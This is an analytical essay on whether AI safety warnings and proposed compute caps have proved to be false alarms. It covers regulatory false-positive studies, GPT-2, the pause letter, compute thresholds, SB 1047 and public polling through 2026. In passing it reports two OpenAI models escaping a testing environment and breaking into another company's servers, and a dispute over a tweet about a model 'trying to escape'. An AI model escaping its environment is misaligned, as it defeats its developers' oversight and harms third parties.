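Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, started instead with the critics' examples. They gathered 88 cases in which someone had alleged needless regulation and checked each against later science. Only four met their definition of a false positive: the 1976 swine flu programme, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American restrictions on irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned.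 The disease returned but did much less damage than officials had feared.

Hansen and Tickner later published the full list, which divides as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
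| Precaution would have created another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |

Critics of precaution had therefore chosen many poor examples of false alarms. Some were very poor, such as the hole in the ozone layer and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Hansen and Tickner suspect that some industries call warnings false alarms as a deliberate strategy, and cite leaked documents showing that companies recruited scientists to deny risks. A claim that a compute control was needless would also deserve checking, especially if it came from a company that had borne its cost.

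The review's 4 false positives in 88 cases don't establish how often precautions are needless, because the largest group of cases is undecided. Of the 32 decided cases, 4 were false positives, or one in eight. If all the undecided cases proved harmless, the figure would be 36 of 64, or more than half.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the reviewers labelled many uncertain risks as real. Regulators often assume the worst when they estimate exposure to a chemical, for example, and Cox says the reviewers treated such assumptions as facts. He says they also sometimes treated a statistical association as proof of cause. He argues that even a risk that doesn't exist could count as real under these criteria. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and published their list so that others could try.

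The definition of a false positive is also demanding, because it requires that regulators acted and that scientists later became highly confident the activity was safe, which the reviewers take to mean at least 67% confidence. A critic on Cambridge Network complains that this leaves out campaigns that never led to regulation, and calls the judgement of confidence subjective. The exclusion is reasonable in a study of whether precaution leads to too much regulation, but it is a serious gap for anyone interested in the reputations of people who give warnings. The claim that the MMR vaccine caused autism counts only as an unregulated alarm, because no government withdrew the vaccine. Yet vaccination rates fell in Britain, and Andrew Wakefield, the doctor who started the scare, lost his licence after regulators found him guilty of dishonesty.

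A compute cap would probably fall outside the definition too. If ten years passed without a catastrophe, few scientists would be 67% confident that uncapped training would have been safe, so the reviewers would have to classify the cap as a case of uncertain evidence. The companies that had paid for the cap would probably not wait for the reviewers before calling it needless.

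## Which AI warnings and compute proposals have been called false alarms

No government has capped AI training, so no cap has yet proved unnecessary. Critics still say that AI safety advocates have raised false alarms. At the DealBook Summit in December 2024, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount the advocates' predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". Most of the critics' examples date from 2019 to 2024.

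Whether the charge is fair depends on what the advocates said. A forecast is a claim that something will happen, such as a billion-dollar cyberattack within two years, and it is wrong if the event doesn't happen in that time. A precaution rests only on the claim that nobody can rule the harm out. One year without the harm does not refute that claim, though many such years in a row should make people doubt it. A policy proposal, such as a licence for training above 10^25 operations, can be a mistake even if the danger is real, because the rule may cost too much or cover the wrong models. Critics often treat precautions and proposals as failed forecasts.

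### GPT-2's staged release

The oldest example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could write coherent paragraphs, but it usually needed a few tries and sometimes made errors such as describing fires under water. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) explains that the company released only a much smaller version because people might use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, or mass-produce abusive posts and spam. OpenAI did not mention any catastrophe. It called the decision an experiment, and said that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and that other researchers could build the same thing.

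OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 doesn't contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", but critics remember the company as having said this and then released the model anyway. In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions at intervals while outside researchers looked for problems, and in November it published the full model. By then researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 they gave the next largest version.

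The precaution may well have been needless, but it did little harm beyond delaying one model by nine months. It still annoyed people. Among the researchers' reactions that Packt Hub collected from the week of the announcement, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and making the results harder to reproduce, while Eric Jang thought the decision would be worthwhile even if it only got researchers talking about misuse. In August 2019 OpenAI did forecast that the problems with large models would grow over time. That forecast has held up well, since much better models now write convincing scams and fake articles.

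### The letter asking for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The laboratories did not pause, and six months later no disaster had occurred.

The open letter that asked for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4 did not predict a disaster or give a date for one. Its signatories wanted time to agree on safety rules. But people don't usually ask an industry to stop at once unless they think its next product may be dangerous, so readers could reasonably conclude that the signatories were afraid of models just beyond GPT-4. Companies have since sold many such models without a catastrophe. The letter also did not define a model's power, as Fortune (2023)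 pointed out, so nobody could say exactly which training runs it covered.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, thought the letter asked for far too little. He wrote in TIME that if somebody built "a too-powerful AI, under present conditions", he expected everyone on Earth to die shortly afterwards. He made this forecast very confidently, but gave no date and did not say how powerful the AI would have to be. If a new model does no harm, Yudkowsky can say that it wasn't powerful enough. He may be right, but an official could not use his forecast to decide which model to stop.

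### Thresholds that existing models had already passed

The critics' best examples are the compute thresholds that advocates proposed in 2023. Several were low enough to cover models that people were already using.

In January 2024 a defender of open-source AI reviewed these proposals. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had suggested strict duties for any model that used at least 10^23 operations, had at least 80 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or scored above 70% on a standard test of knowledge. The critic argued that these duties would have stopped Meta from releasing Llama 2 for anyone to download in July 2023. The critic also wrote that PauseAI had suggested requiring approval for training runs above a certain size, such as one billion parameters, which is smaller than GPT-2's 1.5 billion.

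The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) proposed sorting AI into three tiers under EU law. The strictest tier, which then included about ten developers, ran from 10^23 to 10^26 operations. Developers in this tier would have had to undergo outside audits, maintain tight security, and withdraw any model they could not show to be trustworthy. Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, went further and proposed that nobody outside a single international institution should train a model with more than 10^24 operations.

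The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group in Washington, said at its launch that many other organisations were building credibility to use later, whereas it would push for significant legislation immediately. Its first draft rules would have covered Llama 2. It later moved its high-risk threshold to 3 × 10^24 operations, and developers could not have released models above that threshold for others to download.

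The table lists these proposals alongside models that companies released anyway. The figure for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty.

| Proposal | Threshold (operations) | What would have applied above it | Released models above it |
|---|---|---|---|
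| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | 10^23 | Strict duties | Llama 2 (2023), more than 10^23 |
| The Future Society, 2023 | 10^23 to 10^26 | Audits, security rules, possible withdrawal | DeepSeek-V3 (2024), 3 × 10^24 |
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 | A ban outside one institution | DeepSeek-V3 (2024), 3 × 10^24 |
| Center for AI Policy, by early 2024 | 3 × 10^24 | No public downloads | Falcon 180B (2023), more than 3 × 10^24 |
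| Pause letter, 2023 | None given, but GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 | A pause of at least six months | A handful above 10^26 by 2026 |
| SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26 | Safety assessments, ability to shut down | The same handful |

None of these models has caused a catastrophe. Llama 2 is the best evidence, because anyone could download it and remove its safeguards. Epoch AI, a research group, counted 81 models trained with more than 10^23 operations by 2024, almost half of them available to download. An advocate who thought in 2023 that models of this size needed the strictest controls should have changed their mind by now.

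Miotti's *Taking control* describes the leading models of 2023 as not yet powerful enough to threaten extinction, but it proposed a cap at a twentieth of the compute GPT-4 had used. Such a low cap is defensible because algorithms improve. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, developers under the cap could have matched GPT-4 within about 20 months, and a cap at GPT-4's level would soon have allowed much stronger models. But advocates have to explain this every time, because someone who sees only the number will conclude that they think ChatGPT is dangerous.

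A low cap is also hard to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. By the draft treaty's estimate, 16 such chips can perform 10^22 operations in about a week, so 1,600 could reach 10^24 in the same time, in a building that satellites might miss. The treaty still sets its ban at 10^24, although 50 to 100 models had already passed that level by mid-2025. Its drafters would have preferred to limit training by what the resulting model can do.

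The most extreme demand is also the hardest to trace. Critics say that a group called StopAI wanted to delete every model above 10^23 operations because any of them might suddenly lead to extinction, and that it later removed the demand from its website. The critic who recorded a version of the demand in January 2024 was describing a group advised by the AI company Conjecture, and that group may not be the protest group Stop AI. The protest group's own proposal is hardly more moderate. It wants governments to destroy every model above 10^25 operations and then lower the limit for neural networks to 10^12, which a modern phone can perform in about a second. Stop AI compares this limit with the speed of an old IBM supercomputer, so it seems to have confused total operations with operations per second.

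Stop AI also accepts that its forecast of AI more intelligent than any person within a year or two may be wrong, and says that five years without such AI would be "fine". That would be fine for humanity, but if governments had acted on Stop AI's warning, they would already have destroyed every leading model, and officials might not distinguish Stop AI from more careful advocates.

One remark from this period does look like a failed forecast. The January 2024 critic says that Jeffrey Ladish, who runs a non-profit that demonstrates dangerous AI abilities, urged the government to stop the release of Llama 2. He reportedly thought the model was more likely to cause over $1 billion in damage than under $1 million. He set no deadline, and nobody has added up the damage from scams written with Llama 2, but no known harm from the model comes close to $1 billion.

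Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that most safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral about downloadable models, although critics sometimes treat these proposals as the field's settled policy. It adds that the few organisations with proposals incompatible with downloadable models regarded the effect on those models as collateral damage. That describes their motives fairly, but a developer who could no longer publish a model would care more about the effect.

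### The fight over SB 1047

California's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The compute threshold was a thousand times higher than the one the Center for AI Safety had suggested in 2023, and nobody was known to have trained a covered model when the legislature passed the bill in August 2024. Governor Newsom vetoed it the following month. He objected to the remedy without calling the danger imaginary, arguing that the bill singled out the largest models and might miss smaller dangerous ones.

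Many other opponents also attacked the remedy. *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter in an AI newsletter, called part of the bill unreasonable and predicted that it would stifle open-source work. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) argued that the law should restrict how companies deploy models, not whether they release them, because the biggest companies seldom release models for download and would escape rules on release. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) had already warned that safety rules could leave the most powerful AI to a few rich organisations and anyone willing to steal from them. These objections would still matter if AI were as dangerous as advocates fear, and the last one matters more as AI becomes more powerful.

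SB 1047 contained no forecast, so the years since the veto cannot show that it was a false alarm. Advocates did lose some goodwill over the bill, and the low thresholds proposed in 2023 probably made this worse. The bill's sponsors included the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had proposed a threshold of 10^23 operations a year earlier. An opponent who knew this could easily suspect that the bill's threshold of 10^26 was only a first step. One observer of these disputes thinks that hostility to open-source AI helped turn the "effective accelerationists", a scattered group of anonymous Twitter users who wanted faster progress, into an organised political force. The observer also knew several libertarians who had moved the same way because of SB 1047.

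From the New World's *Progressive “Groups”, AI, and Diminishing Returns* argues that "forgiving their errors and false prophecies is a mistake." It urges the public to remember the bill the next time advocates propose a law, with the aim of making people less likely to respond to them. The essay cites no prediction with a date. The closest is a belief that larger models would keep improving without diminishing returns, which the essay treats as discredited by late 2024. AI has improved enormously since then, though if Kaplan is right about algorithms, larger training runs contributed less to that improvement than many advocates expected.

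Committed opponents clearly remember even a control that was never adopted, which makes proposing one riskier for advocates' reputations. Legislators seem more forgiving. A year after the veto, California passed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator with the same compute threshold, and Newsom signed it.

### A public search for failed predictions

If advocates had made many failed forecasts, their opponents should be able to name some. In early 2025 an advocate described on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular in the field, having asked on Twitter for specific predictions about AI that had already proved false. People offered GPT-2, Yudkowsky's general pessimism and the low thresholds, but none of the replies met the standard. Several published accusations of crying wolf, including one by Roose, did not cite a failed prediction either.

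The advocate conceded that some thresholds had been "unworkably low" and called The Future Society's lower limit a mistake that added to the cry-wolf effect. StopAI's reported demand seemed the clearest case of crying wolf, though the advocate could not verify it and asked critics not to judge the whole movement by its fringe.

The search could easily have missed examples, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, most of the advocate's followers already agreed with the advocate, and the advocate decided which replies counted. It missed Ladish's reported remark about Llama 2, which had been online for a year and comes closer to a failed forecast than anything the search found. The standard also excluded vague warnings, which can mislead people just as badly. The advocate later admitted that this definition of crying wolf might be too pedantic.

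Exaggeration is harder to judge than a dated forecast. In the discussion below the post, a researcher complained that a popular Twitter account had misrepresented their experiment by implying that they had caught an AI model trying to escape in the wild. Another reader found that the tweet quoted the researcher almost word for word but left out that the experimenters had set up the situation. Readers disagreed about whether the tweet was a fair summary or a dishonest one.

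The advocate also defended Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2023 that AI would become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years. Nobody can call that forecast wrong until 2043, which is what critics object to. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that advocates have no sound basis for saying when superintelligence will arrive, and that expressing a guess as a range of probabilities does not make it sound. He observes that the movement's leading thinkers tend to avoid dates, while their followers confidently expect the end within a few years. He compares them with the readers of *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study of economic collapse. The study presented its models as illustrations, but he says that some followers took them literally enough to bring in China's one-child policy and forced sterilisation in India.

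This is probably the critics' best argument, because it explains how a movement could spread a great deal of alarm and leave few failed forecasts behind. It does not show that the danger is unreal, and Landau-Taylor does not claim that it does. He rates the premises of the argument for extinction anywhere from "pretty likely but not proven" to "very unlikely but not disproven". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, add that the field has no standard argument or single text for a critic to answer. (This is Matthew Barnett of the AI company Mechanize, and not the author of *The Closing Window*.)

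The advocate who ran the search wrote that it will be fair to say the field cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years at most. Few others have given critics such a clear test. One reader, who put the chance of doom at about 90%, was willing to accept the damage to their own reputation if humanity survived. By the earlier calculation, if no catastrophe follows a warning that confident, an official's trust should fall from 50% to 9%.

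### The embarrassment predicted for 2028

Some advocates saw the risk to their credibility early. In 2023, a few months after the pause letter, a contributor to the same forum warned that the campaign might have succeeded too soon. The contributor thought dangerous AI was most likely more than ten years away, perhaps twenty or thirty. If so, people in 2028 would have seen the benefits of AI and some everyday harms but nothing close to extinction, and the alarm of 2023 would look "a bit silly". Politicians who had staked their reputations on it would be embarrassed, and leaders would be harder to persuade than before as the world entered the most dangerous period.

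The first reply was that AI would keep doing impressive things even if dangerous AI was decades away, so few people would dismiss the warnings after only ten years. The contributor called this a strong counter-argument and thought it plausible or even likely. Another reader was more confident, expecting AI assistants and automated jobs to keep the public uneasy even if research almost stopped.

A more pessimistic reader thought impressive AI could have the opposite effect. People would enjoy using it, see no large disaster, and conclude that the "doomers" had slowed down something wonderful. If AI caused visible harms, such as lost jobs and misinformation, the public might demand limits on selling it while research into more dangerous systems continued. Another participant doubted that people would ever consider AI harmless, and mentioned a chatbot that had apparently played a part in a suicide.

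With 2028 still more than a year away, the optimistic replies look more accurate than the original warning, mainly because AI has advanced much faster than the contributor expected. But the disagreement was about how people would treat the warnings if progress was slow, so fast progress does not settle it.

### Harm that did not happen and risk that was not there

A model can be released without causing harm because it was safe or because people were lucky. These explanations are easier to tell apart when there are many models. If each of Epoch's 81 models had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by now, the chance of no catastrophe would be under 2%, so the fact that none has happened is strong evidence that the risk was lower. If each model's chance was 1%, the chance of no catastrophe would be about 44%, so the same record is only weak evidence against a risk of 1%. A 1% chance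 of catastrophe from every new model would still justify expensive precautions.

The evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests, because models built in similar ways probably share the same strengths and faults, so 81 models are not 81 separate tests. On the other hand, thousands of people have modified the downloadable models and tried to misuse them. The low thresholds therefore deserve most of the criticism they receive. They covered models already in public use, so the people who proposed them could have seen at the time how much the thresholds would cost and how little sign there was of catastrophe.

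There is much less evidence about the largest models. If five models above 10^26 operations each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be a 59% chance that none of them caused one. Most of the largest models also run on their developers' own computers, where the company can watch for misuse and withdraw a model that causes problems. A critic who infers from Llama 2 that these models are safe is also making a forecast, on less evidence than they would accept from an advocate.

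## How the accusation has affected the field's influence since 2025

In August 2025 two of President Trump's advisers said that events had proved the warnings about AI wrong. If such accusations do lasting damage, we would expect officials and voters to have given later warnings less attention. The sixteen months to December 2026 are a rough test of this, but they can't show how people would react to a needless training cap, because no government had imposed one for them to resent.

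### GPT-5 and the claim that the warnings were wrong

OpenAI promoted GPT-5 more heavily than any company had promoted an AI model before. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, boasted that the model made him feel "useless relative to the AI". GPT-5 set records on standard tests, but Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes a launch full of bugs, after which many people felt that the model was a step backward in everyday use. OpenAI had also shut off its older models without warning. Users disliked the new model's colder manner so much that the company brought one of the old ones back, and Altman admitted that it had botched the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). Much of the disappointment was therefore about the product and its launch, so it is poor evidence of how dangerous AI might become.

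Within days, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, went further. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote, using the usual nickname for people who fear an AI catastrophe. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints his argument that doomers had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave its rivals far behind. Instead, he said, five American companies had models of similar ability and kept overtaking one another. He added that the race could change, a caveat that Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) also reported.

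Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do whatever people can do) a distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong".

Sacks had a reasonable point about one scenario, since a close race is some evidence that no company will pull far ahead. But a take-off would begin only once AI could do most of the work of improving AI, and hardly anyone thought that had happened by August 2025. A close race might also make AI more dangerous, if companies skimp on safety to keep up. Krishnan's claim was weaker. One commentator quoted in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* pointed out that OpenAI had given the name GPT-5 to a cheap, fast model, when it could have given it to one that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5 was weak evidence against imminent AGI if a different choice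 of name would have removed that evidence.

### The fear of a "boy-who-cried-wolf moment"

Advocates themselves were worried about their credibility. In late 2025 *MIT Technology Review* published interviews with prominent figures in AI safety. Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist who conducted them, reports that most of the 20 people he spoke to expected dangerous AI slightly later than they had a year earlier. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". The argument doesn't depend on early dates, but some of the best-known warnings included them.

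Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, feared that such early dates would lead to a "boy-who-cried-wolf moment". She expected it to hurt people who had never predicted them as well as those who had. David Krueger, an AI researcher, similarly worried that if 2027 comes and life still looks normal, people may decide that the whole case for AI risk has failed.

Sacks and Krishnan were thinking partly of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at everything. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, called their posts "deranged and/or dishonest". He replied that he and his colleagues had said from the start that they expected this to happen somewhat later than 2027, and had predicted that critics would call them discredited. Kokotajlo is right about what the scenario said, but he chose a title with a year in it, and many more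 people will remember the title than the qualification.

### How one group's false alarm hurts the others

The economist Jean Tirole explained in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) how people can suffer for the mistakes of others in their group. In his model, an employer or customer deciding how far to trust a stranger can see only part of the stranger's own record, so they also rely on the reputation of the stranger's group. If that reputation is bad, the group's members gain little by behaving well, because few people will trust them anyway. More of them then behave badly, which keeps the reputation bad. A single temporary lapse can leave a group stuck in this cycle, and newcomers may still suffer for it after everyone responsible has left.

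Suppose officials act on 60% of the warnings from each of five AI safety organisations, and one of the five wins an expensive cap that proves needless. Officials who remember which organisation it was might then act on only 10% of its warnings and trust the other four as before. Officials who can't tell the five apart will apply the average, 50%, to all of them. The total loss is the same in both cases, but in the second every organisation loses ten percentage points, including the four that weren't at fault. The organisation that caused the loss bears only a fifth of it, so it has too little reason to be careful.

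Tirole was writing about corruption and the quality of firms' products, and the comparison with advocates is imperfect. An honest forecast that turns out wrong isn't cheating. Advocates also publish under their own names, so an official can check an advocate's record more easily than an employer can check a stranger's.

Few critics seem to distinguish between advocates' predictions. Sacks attributed a single prediction to "Doomers" in general, though many advocates had never made it. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) says that *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both assert that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, which is extremely high but leaves more room for a good outcome than "almost certainly"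 suggests.

### What advocates won and lost in law

Legislators kept passing the field's bills after Sacks's verdict, so the verdict does not seem to have destroyed the field's influence. California enacted SB 53 the following month, New York and Illinois passed similar laws, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers on schedule in August 2026. In October 2025 the US Senate voted to make chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American firms before selling them to China and other countries of concern, according to thezvi's *AI #138 Part 2*.

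The field also suffered losses. In January 2026 the administration loosened its controls on chip exports to China, against the direction of that vote. Congress had rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, so President Trump tried to impose the ban by executive order in December 2025, as Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts. Governor Newsom also vetoed AB 1064, a California bill to protect children from harmful AI, after heavy lobbying by the investment firm a16z and others. That veto is almost no evidence about trust in warnings of catastrophe, since the bill concerned a different danger.

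Trump's policy is also hard to attribute to GPT-5, because he had removed many federal restrictions on AI development in January 2025, seven months before the model appeared. The disappointing product gave Sacks and Krishnan a convenient argument for a policy the administration already had.

Lobbying is another likely cause of the losses. By April 2026 Meta, OpenAI and technology investors allied with Trump were backing super PACs, political funds that can raise unlimited sums. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that these funds accused "doomers" of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Sacks, who had left the White House, started his own super PAC and blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, which suggests that he thought the advocates' warnings still had some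 credibility with the public.

Officials may also refuse compute controls because they think China would gain an advantage, even if they trust the advocates completely. Trump resists slowing AI development for this reason, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). The writer Scott Alexander has argued that safety rules would make little difference to the race. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises his argument: American companies have about ten times as much compute as Chinese ones, while safety rules would add only 1% or 2% to the cost of training. If those figures are right, rivalry with China is a poor reason to reject a reporting duty, and an official who gives that reason may have others. But a training cap would cost far more than 2%, so the objection is much stronger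 there, and an official could raise it without having lost any trust in advocates.

It's also possible that some officials believed the warnings too readily. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that language models will lead to AGI, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who announced the imminent arrival of AGI persuaded the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. The government then wanted to control the technology and had little interest in restraining it. Marcus adds that nobody may listen when AGI does arrive. If he is right about the White House, advocates had plenty of credibility on how powerful AI would become but very little on what to do about it, and a training cap requires both.

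### The return of attention in 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10%.

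More than 100 million people saw Coxon's post within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister asked for an international treaty on superintelligence. Later that month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026). It has not become law. In November Casar said his priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI.

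People still seem to have been listening, but a large audience is weak evidence of trust. Lichtenberg notes that people more senior than Coxon had already said much the same. When Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 with a similar complaint, 6.1 million people saw his post. About a million saw the post by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that the world was "in peril". Coxon resigned seven months after Sharma and reached about a hundred times as many people, but the field's credibility can't have grown that much in between.

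Part of the explanation is that Coxon's warning reached people who already disliked the industry for other reasons. In February and March 2026, polls began to show majorities against building new data centres, largely because of fears about electricity bills. Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for the process by which a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. It can also end, so an advocate who mistakes it for trust may ask for much more than the public will support a year later.

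Incidents probably did more for the field's credibility. In July 2026, after two OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders signed. Advocates had long said that capable models might evade their developers' controls, and officials now had a case they could examine. This was a small prediction compared with the prediction of extinction, but the climate researcher David Rode recommends establishing trust through small predictions first.

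The incident was awkward for some sceptics as well. In the summer of 2025, Marcus had written that he was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which language models truly acted on their own. A year later, two language models had broken into another company's servers. Critics have seldom kept a public record of their own failed forecasts, though one would help officials assess the next warning.

The largest change was at OpenAI. On 30 November 2026 Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). In April OpenAI had been one of the backers of super PACs that attacked "doomers" for wanting restrictions. Altman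 and Brockman may have changed their minds because of their own models' behaviour rather than anything advocates said. Still, officials will find it harder to dismiss advocates who ask for limits when OpenAI is asking for them too.

### Whether the public had stopped believing

The best evidence on public opinion comes from polls in which YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. The table combines the "very" and "somewhat" concerned answers. The figures come from YouGov (2023) for the first poll, MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* for the second, and YouGov for the two in 2025.

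| Date | Concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Concern fell by ten points, but it fell before GPT-5 was released. The first poll was held less than two weeks after the open letter asking for a pause in AI training, when the subject was in the news. By the end of 2024 the letter was no longer news and no disaster had followed, so the drop could be a cry-wolf effect or the result of people thinking about other things. Most of the lost concern had returned by June 2025.

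Polls show no sign that public fear of extinction from AI fell again after August. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63% feared AI could end humanity (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026). The pollsters worded their questions differently, so these figures don't form a trend, but neither suggests a collapse in concern.

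People who found GPT-5 disappointing evidently did not conclude that AI was harmless, since other concerns grew over the same period. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 36% in 2025 to 47% in 2026.

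The public also says it wants controls. In a September survey of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Given a choice of speeds, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly found that most people would rather slow AI than stop it.

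These answers are closer to a response rate than answers about fear are, but giving them commits people to nothing. A voter who supports safety standards in a survey may not care enough to choose a candidate because of them. The Philadelphia Inquirer cites research by the Seismic Foundation, an AI safety campaign group, which found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below lost jobs and damage to relationships. SmarterArticles notes that more than half the respondents to the Yahoo survey thought AI would probably destroy humanity, yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. People can believe a warning and do nothing about it, so advocates may have less influence than the polls suggest even if they have lost no trust.

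### Whether officials had stopped listening

There are no comparable surveys of officials. The closest evidence is a count by ControlAI, a British campaign group, which had briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers in little over a year, according to a February 2026 essay by Gabriel Alfour, who works with the group. Of those lawmakers, 112 had supported its campaign for binding rules on superintelligence. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) argues from this success that advocates should talk openly about extinction instead of retreating to milder subjects. The campaign continued in the months after GPT-5, so that model did not end lawmakers' interest. But legislators who agree to a briefing are likely to be more sympathetic than the rest, and adding their names to a statement commits them to much less than voting for a cap.

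Americans' concern about AI increasingly depends on their politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

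Conservatives have therefore not lost faith in the warnings, but nothing since 2023 has persuaded them either. This matters because a Republican administration decides federal policy. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a group concerned with fairness and accountability, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money on both sides had polarised the field, so that policymakers either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it. If that continues, an official's response to the next warning may depend more on party loyalty than on the advocate's record. A false alarm would then do little damage to advocates' standing with their opponents, who were already ignoring them. The more serious danger would be losing someone like Cruz, who has recently taken an interest and may not do so again.

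### What technical researchers think

AI researchers can judge the arguments for themselves, so an advocate's record should matter less to them. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and 72% wanted more emphasis on safety research.

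The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole human species. An expert can hold that view and still see a one in ten chance of catastrophe eventually. Advocates who emphasise early dates are therefore likely to lose the support of researchers who would otherwise agree with them.

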